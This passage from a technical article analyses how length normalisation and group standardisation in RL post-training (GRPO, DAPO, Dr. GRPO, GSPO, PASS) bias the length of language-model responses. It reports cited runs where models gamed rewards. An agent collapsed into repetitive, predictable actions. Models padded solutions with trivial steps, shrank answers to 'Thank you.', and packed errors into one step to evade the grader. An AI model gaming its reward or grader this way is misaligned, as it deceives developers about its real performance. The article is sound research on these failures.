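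As the agent moved towards predictable behaviour, it solved fewer tasks and more groups failed completely. The prediction reward then determined more of the updates, which pushed the agent further towards predictable behaviour. In a run with groups of eight, the share of groups that failed completely rose from roughly half to 100%. Wang resumed one collapsed run without the division, 70 steps after its success rate first reached zero, but the agent solved nothing in the next 50 steps because there were no successes left to learn from.

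Random rewards with the same variance as the prediction rewards reduced success to 23.4%, but the agent didn't collapse completely. Amplified noise can therefore damage training, while full collapse seems to require a reward the agent can learn to control.

Most of these comparisons rest on one run each, with one model family and one type of prediction reward. Ordinary variation between runs can't easily explain the gap between about 1% and 50% success, but the smaller differences in the table are less reliable.

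Outside agent tasks, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also found that training improved faster and reached higher peak rewards without dividing by reward spread. Its rewards measure the quality of open-ended responses. Dividing by the spread gives a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 the same advantages as a group with 0, 0.5 and 1, although the first group's quality gap is a tenth as large.

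### What happened to length

The collapsed ALFWorld episodes became longer, running to the 50-step limit while the agent repeated actions whose results it could predict. In a replay of the collapsed 1.7B model, 93% of actions repeated the previous one, compared with 21% for a healthy model. The agent visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode instead of 4.6. Its actions were almost always valid and its predictions were in the right format, but it solved no tasks.

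Wang doesn't report how many tokens the model wrote per step in these runs. The paper describes a fall from 179 to 36 tokens per step in an 8B run, but that run had no prediction reward and instead used an extra loss term to train the model directly to reproduce correct predictions. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* therefore shows how a small step reward can dominate training, but it doesn't show that such a reward shortens text.

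The division is also not necessary for answer-length collapse. The PURE runs that ended in "Thank you." or empty responses didn't divide by reward spread. Step scores made up all or most of the reward in those runs, so collapse didn't require amplifying them.

In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, using groups of sixteen responses. Responses became much shorter, though the extra reward depended on the length of the whole response, not on its steps. Correct answers earned a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity, and wrong answers had a separate length term with a weight of 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10.

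With a weight of only 0.01, responses on MATH-500 fell from 5,553 to 901 tokens and accuracy fell from 88.8% to 65.8%. Both larger weights also led to collapse. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the length term applied to wrong answers. They argue that it steadily shortens responses in groups with both right and wrong answers, and causes very large updates when all sixteen answers are wrong.

The evidence for this cause is weak. One of the two runs with a weight of zero also collapsed, ending at 591 tokens and 59.6% accuracy. Among the nonzero weights, the smallest led to the earliest collapse. The printed reward formula also gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, although the analysis is based on a length penalty. The updates can't grow without limit, because no advantage in a group of sixteen can exceed 3.75.

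The brevity bonus is at least as plausible a cause, since all these runs shared it. When every answer in a group is correct and in the right format, the bonus accounts for all the differences in reward, and dividing by their spread scales them up to the normal range. This would favour the shortest correct response however small the bonus was. It would also explain why a run could collapse without any length term for wrong answers, although the other run with that term's weight set to zero ended at 2,255 tokens with 84.4% accuracy.

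Dividing by the spread can also lengthen responses. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Responses grew faster and stayed longer with the division than without it. Training on only the negative advantages produced lengths similar to those with the division, while training on only the positive ones produced lengths similar to those without it. The division had made some advantages up to twenty times larger, and the negative updates lowered the probability of every token in a failed response, including the end-of-sequence token, which made the model less likely to stop.

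## What dividing step returns by length changes

Dividing the sum of a response's step rewards by the number of steps turns total reward into average reward. Suppose a response has n steps with an average reward of r̄, and the model adds a step with reward x. The average then changes by

(x − r̄) / (n + 1).

When the return is the sum of the step rewards, an extra step raises it if that step's reward is above zero. When the return is the average, an extra step raises it only if its reward is above the average of the steps already written. Averaging therefore removes the automatic incentive to write long responses when rewards are positive and short ones when they are negative. The model can still raise its return by choosing steps that score well and leaving out those that don't.

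### Total and average reward compared

The step rewards in this table are invented.

| Step rewards | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| The same four, then four trivial steps at 0.95 | 6.8 | 0.85 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| −0.1, −0.2, −0.4, −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.25 |
| The same four, then four trivial steps at −0.05 | −1.2 | −0.15 |

With the positive rewards, the sum is highest when the model writes all four steps, but the mean is highest when it stops after the first. Every later step scores below 0.9, so continuing would lower the mean, even if the solution needs those steps. Dividing by length can therefore create an incentive to stop early.

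Padding can also still raise the return after dividing by length. Adding four trivial steps that each score 0.95 raises the mean of the four-step response from 0.75 to 0.85. No number of such steps can lift the mean above 0.95, whereas the sum would keep growing.

With the negative rewards, stopping after the first step scores higher than completing all four under both rules, but dividing by length cuts its lead from 0.9 to 0.15. An outcome reward of 0.5 for finishing the solution, added after the division, is then enough to put the four-step response ahead under the mean (0.25 against −0.1) but not under the sum (−0.5 against −0.1). If every response fails, the smaller lead makes little difference because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards. In a group with two short and two long responses, the short ones get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1 under either rule.

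The trivial steps at −0.05 lower the sum but raise the mean, so averaging can reward padding that summing would penalise. This matters for on-policy distillation, where the teacher's reward is negative on average. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens with a mean reward of −0.05, and the model adds 1,000 tokens of repeated text at −0.001 each. The sum falls from −50 to −51, but the mean rises from −0.05 to about −0.026. Luo and colleagues found that repeated text earned higher rewards than other text in their distillation runs, although those runs used neither sums nor averages.

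### High averages without a solution

Averaging also does little to discourage harmless remarks that score well. In the nine-step response that Cheng and colleagues took from a PURE run, the three thinking steps scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, and most of the solution steps contained errors. The whole response averages 0.28 and the thinking steps alone average 0.903, so stopping before the solution still earns a higher return. Even if all six solution steps had scored 0.90, the complete response would average 0.901, slightly less than the thinking steps alone. A single harmless phrase scoring 0.97 would have a higher average than either.

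The highest possible average is the score of the best step the model can write. The model can reach it with one such step or with fifty, so the maximum does not depend on length. If "Thank you." scores higher than any line of mathematics, then dividing by length ranks a response of only "Thank you." first, and only another reward, such as one for the correct result, can lower its rank.

Dividing by length penalises steps that earn nothing. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) describes a training run for an agent that operates iOS apps, with up to 30 steps per task and no negative rewards. A failed step earned 0, the same as a neutral one, so the agent could change its return only by collecting more positive credit. If each successful step earned 1, three successes would total 3 whether or not three failures followed, but the failures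 would lower the average from 1 to 0.5. In a later version, the researchers gave wrong actions and failed endings negative rewards instead, which penalises mistakes without giving the agent a reason to quit after one easy success.

### Leaving the outcome reward undivided

Averaging can do more harm than good if the average includes the outcome reward. The model in the earlier example solves a problem with probability 0.6 when it takes ten steps and 0.2 when it takes two. The outcome reward is 1, and the average reward per step is c.

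| What the algorithm divides by the number of steps | Ten steps | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 + 10c | 0.2 + 2c |
| All rewards, including the outcome | 0.06 + c | 0.10 + c |
| Step rewards only | 0.6 + c | 0.2 + c |

Dividing both the final-answer reward and the step rewards by the number of steps makes the two-step response score higher at every value of c, even though it succeeds a third as often. A correct answer is then worth 0.5 after two steps but only 0.1 after ten. Dividing only the step rewards leaves the ten-step response ahead by 0.4 at every value of c, which is the difference in success rate. The step rewards then favour neither length in this example, because all steps earn the same on average.

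The total of the step rewards should also grow with the number of steps, since otherwise there is no count effect to remove. PURE's min-form totals don't grow with the number of steps. Dividing a total of 0.6 by three steps would give 0.2, and dividing it by six would give 0.1, so the model would gain by merging steps. Potential-based rewards have the same problem because they telescope.

### All steps, remaining steps, tokens or a fixed maximum

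A return-to-go sums only the rewards from the current step onward, but the divisor may count either the remaining steps or all the steps in the response. Suppose every step scores 0.8, so the average is the same at every length. The table shows the return at step five if the response ends there and if it continues to step ten.

| Return at step five | Ends at step five | Ends at step ten |
|---|---|---|
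| Sum from step five on | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| That sum divided by all steps | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| That sum divided by the remaining steps | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| That sum divided by a fixed maximum of 20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Average of the whole response, for every step | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Dividing the return-to-go by the total number of steps removes the length bias at step one but not at step five, where continuing still yields three times the return of stopping. The bias remains because the divisor counts the first four steps, whose rewards the return-to-go excludes. The same problem occurs when an algorithm splits one score equally among tokens. Giving every step the average reward of the whole response avoids the bias but no longer credits each step separately.

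Dividing by the number of remaining steps, counting the current one, still gives different steps different returns and has no length bias when all steps score the same. However, it compares later steps with the current step, not with the whole response. In the response that scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, the return at step three is 0.6 if the response ends there and 0.65 if it continues to step four. Continuing raises this return even though the fourth step lowers the average of the whole response from 0.77 to 0.75. The model therefore has a reason to continue after a weak step and to stop after a strong one.

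Dividing by the number of tokens makes the result depend on the length of each step. If that four-step response has 400 tokens, its total of 3.0 becomes 0.0075 per token. The model can double this figure by saying the same things in 200 tokens, or by splitting the 400 tokens into eight steps that still average 0.75. Shortening the response might be useful, but splitting it into more steps is step inflation. When the total is negative, the model gains by padding its steps, which spreads the same penalty over more tokens.

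An algorithm could instead give each token the score of its step and then average over tokens. Splitting a step in two would no longer help if each half got the same score as the original step, but a long step would count for more than a short one. The model could raise its average by writing more in the steps that score well and less in the difficult ones.

Dividing every return by the same fixed maximum, such as the longest permitted response length, does not change how the responses rank, and the result is still a total. Group standardisation then cancels the constant, as it cancels any fixed weight on the only reward that varies. PURE divides by such a maximum only to calculate its baseline. A fixed maximum can affect training when it is used in the loss. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes how the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO divides the loss by a fixed maximum instead of each response's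 own length. This removes a division by response length, whereas dividing a return by a fixed maximum neither removes nor adds one.

The order of the operations matters as well. Process-reward GRPO subtracts the mean step reward m from every step and then sums, which charges the response m for each remaining step. If the algorithm divides this sum by the number of remaining steps, the result is

[Gₜ − m(n − t + 1)] / (n − t + 1) = Gₜ / (n − t + 1) − m.

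After dividing by length, the total subtraction is m for every response, whatever its length, instead of m for each step. Dividing each reward before subtracting the mean gives a different result, and can work very badly, as one of the reward schemes discussed below shows.

### PASS and the cumulative trap

Wang and colleagues' *Process Advantage Signal Shaping* (PASS) method includes a length division called Divide-Length. PASS sits between the source of the step rewards, which can be a PRM or a distillation teacher, and GRPO's clipped objective. Divide-Length addresses the "cumulative trap", in which answer length depends on the sign of the summed rewards. It replaces the cumulative objective with an "average-value-density score".

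The other two parts of PASS deal with different problems. Advantage Fusion standardises the process, outcome and format rewards separately within each group before combining them, so that the spread of one doesn't set the scale of another. Keeping them separate also makes it possible to divide the process part by length without dividing the outcome part. Chunk-by-Value sets the boundaries between steps by grouping neighbouring stretches of text with similar process rewards into chunks, and it gives everything in a chunk the same credit.

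Chunking by value could reduce the reward for some forms of padding. If a model splits one operation into five steps that all score 0.95, a method that merges them into a single chunk could count them once instead of five times. But if the average weights each chunk by its number of tokens, the extra text would still be rewarded.

Wang and colleagues tested PASS with a learned PRM on mathematics and with a distillation signal on multi-hop question answering, which requires combining facts from several sources. They also used two ways of standardising rewards. In each setting, PASS solved more problems at the first attempt than the corresponding GRPO baseline. These gains come from the three parts of PASS combined, so they are better evidence for PASS as a whole than for dividing by length. The share of problems solved also doesn't show whether responses became longer or shorter.

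### From 19 steps to 39

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example of a model padding its solutions to raise an average, in *SPARK* (since renamed *ScalePRM*). They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 113,000 worked solutions in which tags marked off each step, so the model learned to write its own step boundaries and could move them. They then trained it with GRPO on 17,000 mathematics problems, with sixteen solutions of up to 2,048 tokens per problem.

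Their reward model, a generative PRM with 14 billion parameters, wrote out a check of every step, marked the step correct or incorrect, and ended with a yes or no on the answer. It had no reference answers to consult. In the scheme called Step-Augmented Process Rewards, a solution with k correct steps out of n received

0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y,

where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A solution in the wrong format received nothing.

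Using a step average instead of a step total limits the effect of padding. A solution that the reward model accepts gets at least 0.6, and one that it rejects gets at most 0.4, so padding cannot lift a rejected solution above an accepted one. Among solutions with the same verdict, though, a higher step average k/n means a higher reward, and adding a correct step to a solution with at least one incorrect step always raises k/n. With two incorrect steps, the average is 0.80 for ten steps, 0.90 for twenty and 0.95 for forty.

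The 40% weight makes these gains small, but GRPO magnifies them when all the verdicts in a group agree. Suppose the reward model rejects all sixteen solutions and each has two incorrect steps. Eight of them have ten steps and earn 0.32, and the other eight have twenty steps and earn 0.36. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the shorter solutions −1 and the longer ones +1. This gap is as large as the one between right and wrong answers in an evenly divided group.

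In the training run, the reward and the average number of steps per solution rose together. Rahman and colleagues show two solutions to the same problem, which asks for the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The model's solution had 19 steps after 80 training steps and 39 steps after 270 training steps. The earlier solution introduced the two numbers and converted them to base 10 in two steps, while the later one took nine, one of which consists only of the sentence "This simplifies to b + 7."

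Both solutions reach the correct answer, 70. If the reward model marked every step in both as correct, both received the maximum reward and the twenty extra steps gained nothing on this problem. The incentive to add steps comes from solutions with at least one step marked wrong, and the trained model presumably came to add them even on problems where it made no mistakes.

The longer solution contains a mistake that illustrates the dilution. It lists 14 among the divisors of 56 greater than 16, then discards it two steps later. If the reward model counted this as an error, it lowered the normalised return by 0.4/39, or about 0.01. In a 19-step solution, one error lowers it by about 0.02.

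The growth does not seem to have been useful. Averaged over MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, this scheme was the least accurate of the four that Rahman and colleagues tried with the same reward model, which suggests that smaller steps did not help the model to reason more carefully.

### Step inflation without a step average in the reward

The number of steps grew even more under Selective Advantage, a scheme whose reward contains no step average. The scheme starts from the advantage that a whole solution receives from the final verdict. It keeps this advantage for steps marked correct when the advantage is positive and for steps marked incorrect when it is negative. All other steps get zero.

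According to Rahman and colleagues, the reward model had trouble checking long solutions and marked few of their steps as incorrect, so most steps kept their advantage and the selection had almost no effect. This holds for solutions with a positive advantage, but when the advantage is negative, the rule sets the advantage of steps marked *correct* to zero, so a reward model that misses errors removes most of the penalty.

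GRPO's loss could explain the growth, because it averages over the tokens in each response, so the penalty's effect depends on the share of tokens that carry it. Suppose a failed solution has two steps marked incorrect and all its steps are equally long. With ten steps, the penalty falls on a fifth of the tokens, and with forty steps, on a twentieth. The loss can therefore reintroduce a step average that the designer left out of the reward. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and checking it would require a run with the same rule but a different loss.

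### Why another scheme ended in single steps

Under Global Step-Reward, which Rahman and colleagues took from an earlier method called RL Tango, the model did the opposite and put its whole solution into one step. Each correct step in a solution with K steps earns +1/K and each incorrect step −1/K. The algorithm subtracts the mean of all the step rewards in the group from each reward, divides by their standard deviation, and sums the normalised rewards from the current step to the end. This sum has a weight of 0.2, and the advantage from the final verdict 0.8.

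Dividing each step's reward by the number of steps, K, does not by itself favour one correct step over several, because the scheme then adds the divided rewards together. Four correct steps earn 0.25 each and total 1, the same as one correct step. Rahman and colleagues attribute the collapse in answer length to this division, arguing that a single correct step earns 1/1 = 1 while several steps earn diluted rewards, but their argument leaves out the sum.

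The bias appears when the algorithm subtracts the mean from each step. If μ is the group's mean step reward and σ the standard deviation, a solution with K correct steps starts with a step advantage of

(1 − Kμ) / σ.

If a group contains a one-step solution and a four-step solution, and every step is correct, the five step rewards are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The one-step solution gets an advantage of (1 − 0.4)/0.3 = +2. The four-step solution gets (1 − 4 × 0.4)/0.3 = −2 at its first step, and all four of its steps have negative advantages. Subtracting the mean at each step imposes the same per-step penalty as PURE's failed baseline, and the penalty likewise becomes a bonus when the mean is negative.

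A single-step solution can also get a large advantage when it first appears. Suppose all sixteen solutions to an easy problem are correct, fifteen in six steps and one in a single step. The verdicts contribute nothing because they are all the same. The single-step solution's step reward is 1, while the other 90 step rewards in the pool are 0.17 each. Standardising the pool gives the single step an advantage of 9.5, or 1.9 after the 0.2 weight. The first step of a six-step solution gets −0.13 after weighting. Each solution's step rewards total 1, but the advantages differ because the algorithm standardises the rewards before adding them up, as in the runs in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*.

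The grading also encouraged the model to use a single step. When a solution was one long step, the reward model still tried to split it into parts, and it usually marked the first part correct. The solution then counted as one correct step, even if mistakes came later. A solution in ten marked steps with one error totals 0.8, so hiding the error inside a single step raised the total by 0.2, even before any mean was subtracted. Dividing after the sum, as in the formula for the remaining steps, would remove the penalty per step but not this incentive.

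The step count fell to one, but Rahman and colleagues say that the single step contained the entire solution. Like PURE's one-step responses, this result shows a collapse in the number of steps and is not evidence of answer-length collapse.

### Step penalties

Rahman and colleagues say that the single-step solutions, and the inflation under Selective Advantage, occurred "without step penalties". They give no formula or size for the penalties that other runs presumably used. The same per-step penalty couldn't have corrected both failures. It might restrain Selective Advantage, but Global Step-Reward already penalises extra steps whenever the mean is positive, so it would need a penalty for too few steps.

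Even where a per-step penalty pushes in the right direction, GRPO cancels the penalty's weight when all the responses in a group earn the same top reward. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that responses longer than the group's average then get a negative advantage. For example, if four correct solutions have 5, 6, 7 and 10 steps, the ten-step solution gets an advantage of −1.60 at any penalty above zero, apart from the effect of the small constant in GRPO's denominator. Training then makes that correct solution less likely because the other three were shorter, even if its extra steps were sound.

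The accuracy results give no strong reason to accept these complications. Selective Advantage had the highest average across the three benchmarks, 44.0%, but a single AIME problem changes that average by 1.1 points. Global Step-Reward scored 41.2%, and a scheme that used only the reward model's final verdict, with no step count in the reward, scored 41.1%.

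## What dividing the training loss by length changes

After calculating the advantages, GRPO divides the sum of each response's token terms by the response's length, so the loss is length-normalised even if the rewards are not.

Dividing the loss by a response's length has the same effect as dividing each of that response's advantages by its length. This happens after the algorithm has compared the responses, whereas PASS's Divide-Length divides the returns before the comparison. Suppose one response earns 3.0 over four steps and another earns 2.0 over two. Dividing the returns by the number of steps gives 0.75 and 1.0, so the two-step response ranks higher. If the algorithm compares the totals instead, the four-step response gets an advantage of +1 and the two-step one −1. With steps of 100 tokens, dividing the loss turns these into +0.0025 and −0.005 per token. Dividing by length can't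 change the signs, so training still makes the four-step response more likely and the two-step one less likely.

### Three ways to divide the loss

Two later variants of GRPO use other divisors. DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) divides by the total number of tokens in the group. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", which divides by a constant.

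In the formulas below, G is the number of responses in the group, Tᵢ is the number of tokens in response i, and φᵢₜ is the advantage times the clipped probability ratio for token t of that response. L is a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may write. The formulas leave out any penalty for moving away from a reference model.

| Method | Objective for one group | Weight on each φᵢₜ |
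|---|---|---|
| GRPO | (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ φᵢₜ | 1/(G · Tᵢ) |
| DAPO | (1/ΣᵢTᵢ) Σᵢ Σₜ φᵢₜ | 1/(all tokens in the group) |
| Dr. GRPO | (1/G) Σᵢ (1/L) Σₜ φᵢₜ | 1/(G · L) |

Dr. GRPO also changes the advantage inside φ, because it subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

DAPO and Dr. GRPO both give every token within a group the same weight, but only Dr. GRPO does so across groups. If the responses to one prompt total 2,000 tokens and those to another total 20,000, DAPO gives each token in the second group a tenth of the weight it gives each token in the first.

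An algorithm's name doesn't reliably show which divisor a training run used. In March 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divided the loss by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect that the habit came from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division only changes the scale. The defaults for GRPO have since moved away from dividing by response length. Sullivan and Koller (2025) note in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that the GRPO trainer in TRL, a widely used library, follows DAPO's rule. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report in *Balanced Aggregation* that verl, another common framework, does too.

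### Short correct responses and long incorrect ones

When a response's advantage is +1, GRPO gives each token a weight of 0.01 if the response is 100 tokens long and 0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long. The gradients of the tokens' log-probabilities add up to the gradient of the whole response's log-probability, so dividing the loss by length has the same effect on the update as dividing the response's advantage by its length.

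| Response | Advantage | Advantage divided by length |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 |
| Incorrect, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 |
| Incorrect, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 |

Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that GRPO favours shorter responses when they are correct and longer ones when they are incorrect. If one correct response is a tenth as long as another, GRPO encourages each of its tokens ten times as strongly. It likewise discourages each token of an incorrect response ten times as strongly when the response is a tenth as long.

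These two preferences can cancel out. In the table, the two short responses average zero, and so do the two long ones. If the model is equally accurate at every length, dividing the loss by length therefore doesn't push the average length up or down.

Dividing the loss by length can make training favour stopping or continuing when the text so far already predicts the result. Suppose a response contains a mistake in its first 100 tokens, and its expected advantage is −0.8 whether it stops there or continues to 1,000 tokens. After the division, stopping gives −0.008 and continuing gives −0.0008, so training favours continuing. If the response starts well and its expected advantage is +0.8, the values are +0.008 and +0.0008, so training favours stopping. Without the division, stopping and continuing would have the same value in both cases.

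This bias is more limited than the one from dividing an outcome reward by the number of steps. In the earlier example, dividing the reward put a two-step response with a 20% success rate ahead of a ten-step one with 60%. Dividing the loss can't cause this reversal, because it doesn't change the sign of a response's advantage. If the group's average success rate is 40%, the ten-step response still has a positive advantage on average, and the two-step response a negative one.

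### Summed step rewards in a length-normalised loss

Step rewards add a second source of length bias, which dividing the loss doesn't remove. Suppose that a response has K steps of equal length, each with a score of −a, and the algorithm sums the scores from each step to the end. The return is −aK at the first step, −a(K − 1) at the second, and −a at the last. Leaving out the baseline, the length-normalised loss averages these returns over the response:

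−a[K + (K − 1) + … + 1] / K = −a(K + 1)/2.

This gives −2.5a for a four-step response and −10.5a for a twenty-step one. The steps are equally good in both, yet the longer response gets more than four times the negative weight. If each step scored +a instead, it would get more than four times the positive weight.

A longer response has more tokens, and each of its early tokens has a larger return. Dividing the loss by length corrects only for the number of tokens.

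| Calculation, with M tokens per step | 4 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Summed returns, loss not divided | −10aM | −210aM |
| Summed returns, loss divided by response length | −2.5a | −10.5a |
| Each return divided by its remaining steps, loss divided by response length | −a | −a |

In the last row, every return equals −a, so the average is −a however many steps the response has.

Apart from a constant factor, dividing the loss by length has the same effect on credit as dividing each return by the total number of steps in the response. It therefore leaves the same bias towards stopping at every step except the first.

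Process-reward GRPO can create this situation even when no step has a negative reward, because it subtracts the mean step reward m from each step's reward. A step with zero reward then counts as −m, and the formula applies with a = m.

### Experiments with Dr. GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues developed their argument to explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training. DeepSeek trained the model by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. Many researchers took the longer responses as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work, but Liu, Chen and colleagues suggested that part of the growth came from the loss.

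Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on problems from the MATH dataset with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. A response earned a reward of 1 if it contained the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under both algorithms, responses lengthened as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept lengthening after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this later growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, incorrect responses were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was no lower. A comparison on a version of Llama-3.2-3B with extra mathematical pretraining gave a similar result. Liu, Chen and colleagues plot the lengths but don't give the averages.

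The results fit the paper's argument, but Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation as well as the division by length. Dividing by the standard deviation can also lengthen responses, as it did in the runs on the Countdown puzzle, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from removing the length divisor.

The measurements in *R²PO* (2026) are also inconclusive. The paper compares a base model with the same model after 100 steps of GRPO, using 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. Correct responses stayed at 212 tokens on average, while incorrect ones grew from 281 to 295. This is consistent with the argument, but a 5% increase on so few problems is weak evidence, and there was no run of GRPO without division by length for comparison.

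*RL in Name Only?* (2025) attributes much of the length bias to training on incorrect responses. In its experiments with a simpler method, F-ISFT, a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct ones. This could happen without dividing the loss by length, since penalising failed responses also makes the model less likely to stop.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, although they designed their test for another purpose. They trained two versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 40,000 mathematics problems. One learned only from responses with positive advantages and the other only from responses with negative advantages. Because each version learned from only one sign, the preference for short correct responses couldn't cancel the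 preference for long incorrect ones, so any length bias should be easy to see.

Mu and colleagues then repeated both runs with Dr. GRPO. They don't report response lengths for this comparison, but they tested each model with limits of 32,768 and 8,192 tokens. The drop in accuracy under the lower limit roughly indicates how often the model needed a long response.

| Training | Loss divided by length | AIME 2024 accuracy | Drop at 8,192 tokens |
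|---|---|---|---|
| Negative advantages only | Yes | 34.95% | 5.26 points |
| Negative advantages only | No | 33.18% | 4.90 points |
| Positive advantages only | Yes | 34.01% | 3.75 points |
| Positive advantages only | No | 33.65% | 3.70 points |

The model trained on negative advantages depended more on long responses in both cases, and changing the loss barely reduced that dependence. The results on AMC23 were similar. If the length divisor had been the main reason for the long responses, removing it should have narrowed the difference between the two kinds of training more. However, the 8,192-token limit in training may have held back growth in length in every run.

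### When removing the division lengthens responses

Removing the division by length can also make responses longer. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found this with the reinforcement learning algorithm GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*.

GSPO uses one probability ratio for the whole response instead of one per token:

sᵢ = [π(yᵢ) / π_old(yᵢ)]^(1/Tᵢ).

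Here yᵢ is the response, π is its probability under the current model, and π_old is its probability under the model that generated it. The exponent 1/Tᵢ stops the ratio from becoming extreme for long responses, but it also puts a factor of 1/Tᵢ into the gradient. The proposed method, LUSPO, cancels that factor by multiplying each response's term by Tᵢ.

Liu, Yin and colleagues trained two text models on about 17,000 mathematics problems with each algorithm. On the validation set, the average response lengths were:

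| Model | GSPO | LUSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 tokens | 3,940 tokens |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 tokens | 11,014 tokens |

Accuracy also rose. The smaller model averaged 41.3% over four mathematics benchmarks with LUSPO and 37.3% with GSPO. The larger model averaged 80.0% and 68.0% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems.

The opposite changes under Dr. GRPO and LUSPO are compatible, because dividing by length favours both short correct responses and long incorrect ones. Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that these effects roughly balance in GRPO, so the bias has little influence there. GSPO clips whole responses, and its usual clipping limits remove more negative responses than positive ones from the update. The positive responses then dominate, and dividing by length favours the shorter ones. This explanation is plausible, but Liu, Yin and colleagues didn't train GRPO with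 and without its length divisor, so they support their claim about GRPO only by argument.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images as well as text, also showed a "response length collapse" when trained with GSPO on ViRL39K, a set of science and diagram questions. Its responses gradually shortened with GSPO, but grew with GRPO and stayed fairly long with LUSPO. GRPO also divides by length, so the division alone can't have caused the shortening. But GSPO and LUSPO differ only in that division, which suggests that GSPO's responses wouldn't have shortened without it.

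The training data also affected response length. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added the mathematics problems, each with a blank image, responses grew even with GSPO. They attribute this to the longer reasoning those problems require. With or without the added problems, the model trained with GSPO averaged 43.6% over six benchmarks, compared with 39.2% before training. The shorter responses therefore seem to have done little harm to the scores, although the two runs used different training data. The shortening was a milder failure than the near-empty responses in the PURE runs.

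### Averaging over tokens instead of responses

DAPO's rule gives every token the same weight, so long responses have more influence in total than short ones. Huang and colleagues call the result "sign-length coupling". Suppose that eight correct responses have 500 tokens each and an advantage of +1, and eight incorrect ones have 1,000 tokens each and an advantage of −1. The incorrect responses then supply 8,000 of the 12,000 token terms, twice as many as the correct ones. Under GRPO's rule, the correct and incorrect responses would have equal total weight.

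Their alternative, Balanced Aggregation, averages separately over the tokens of the positive responses and the tokens of the negative responses, then combines the two averages according to the number of responses on each side. Tokens on the same side have equal weight, so a long correct response still counts for more than a short correct one, but longer incorrect responses no longer give the negative side extra weight.

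Huang and colleagues compared the three rules with two models and two sets of mathematics problems. They used sixteen responses per prompt and a reward for the correct result, and limited responses to 2,048 tokens for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 8,192 for Qwen3-1.7B. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics and programming benchmarks, at its peak and after 500 training steps.

| Model and training data | GRPO's rule | DAPO's rule | Balanced |
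|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 / 34.5 | 36.0 / 33.6 | 36.3 / 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 / 31.7 | 35.4 / 32.9 | 34.2 / 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 / 44.8 | 48.8 / 43.6 | 49.3 / 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 / 46.1 | 48.4 / 43.5 | 48.8 / 46.4 |

They conclude that DAPO's rule suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B and GRPO's rule suits Qwen3-1.7B. They explain this by two measurements. Response lengths varied more in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which makes the unequal token weights in GRPO's rule more harmful. Qwen3-1.7B had a larger gap in length between correct and incorrect responses, so the extra weight that DAPO's rule puts on incorrect responses does more harm there.

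The accuracy figures support this only in part. Qwen2.5-Math-7B finished with higher accuracy under GRPO's rule on DAPO-17k, and Qwen3-1.7B reached a slightly higher peak accuracy under DAPO's rule on Polaris. Many of the differences are below one point. The two models also differ in size, pretraining and token limits, so the comparison can't establish that length variation and the length gap determine which rule works better.

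Huang and colleagues also report that the training loss drifted well above zero with DAPO's rule and stayed near zero with the other two. Arithmetic alone would produce this drift, even in healthy training. In the example with 500 and 1,000 tokens, the average advantage per token is −4,000/12,000, or −0.33, so the loss, which is the negative of the objective, starts at +0.33. The extra weight on long incorrect responses does not necessarily bias the expected update either, because longer responses also contribute more terms to an ordinary policy gradient. However, it can make updates noisier, which may explain the larger falls in accuracy late in training.

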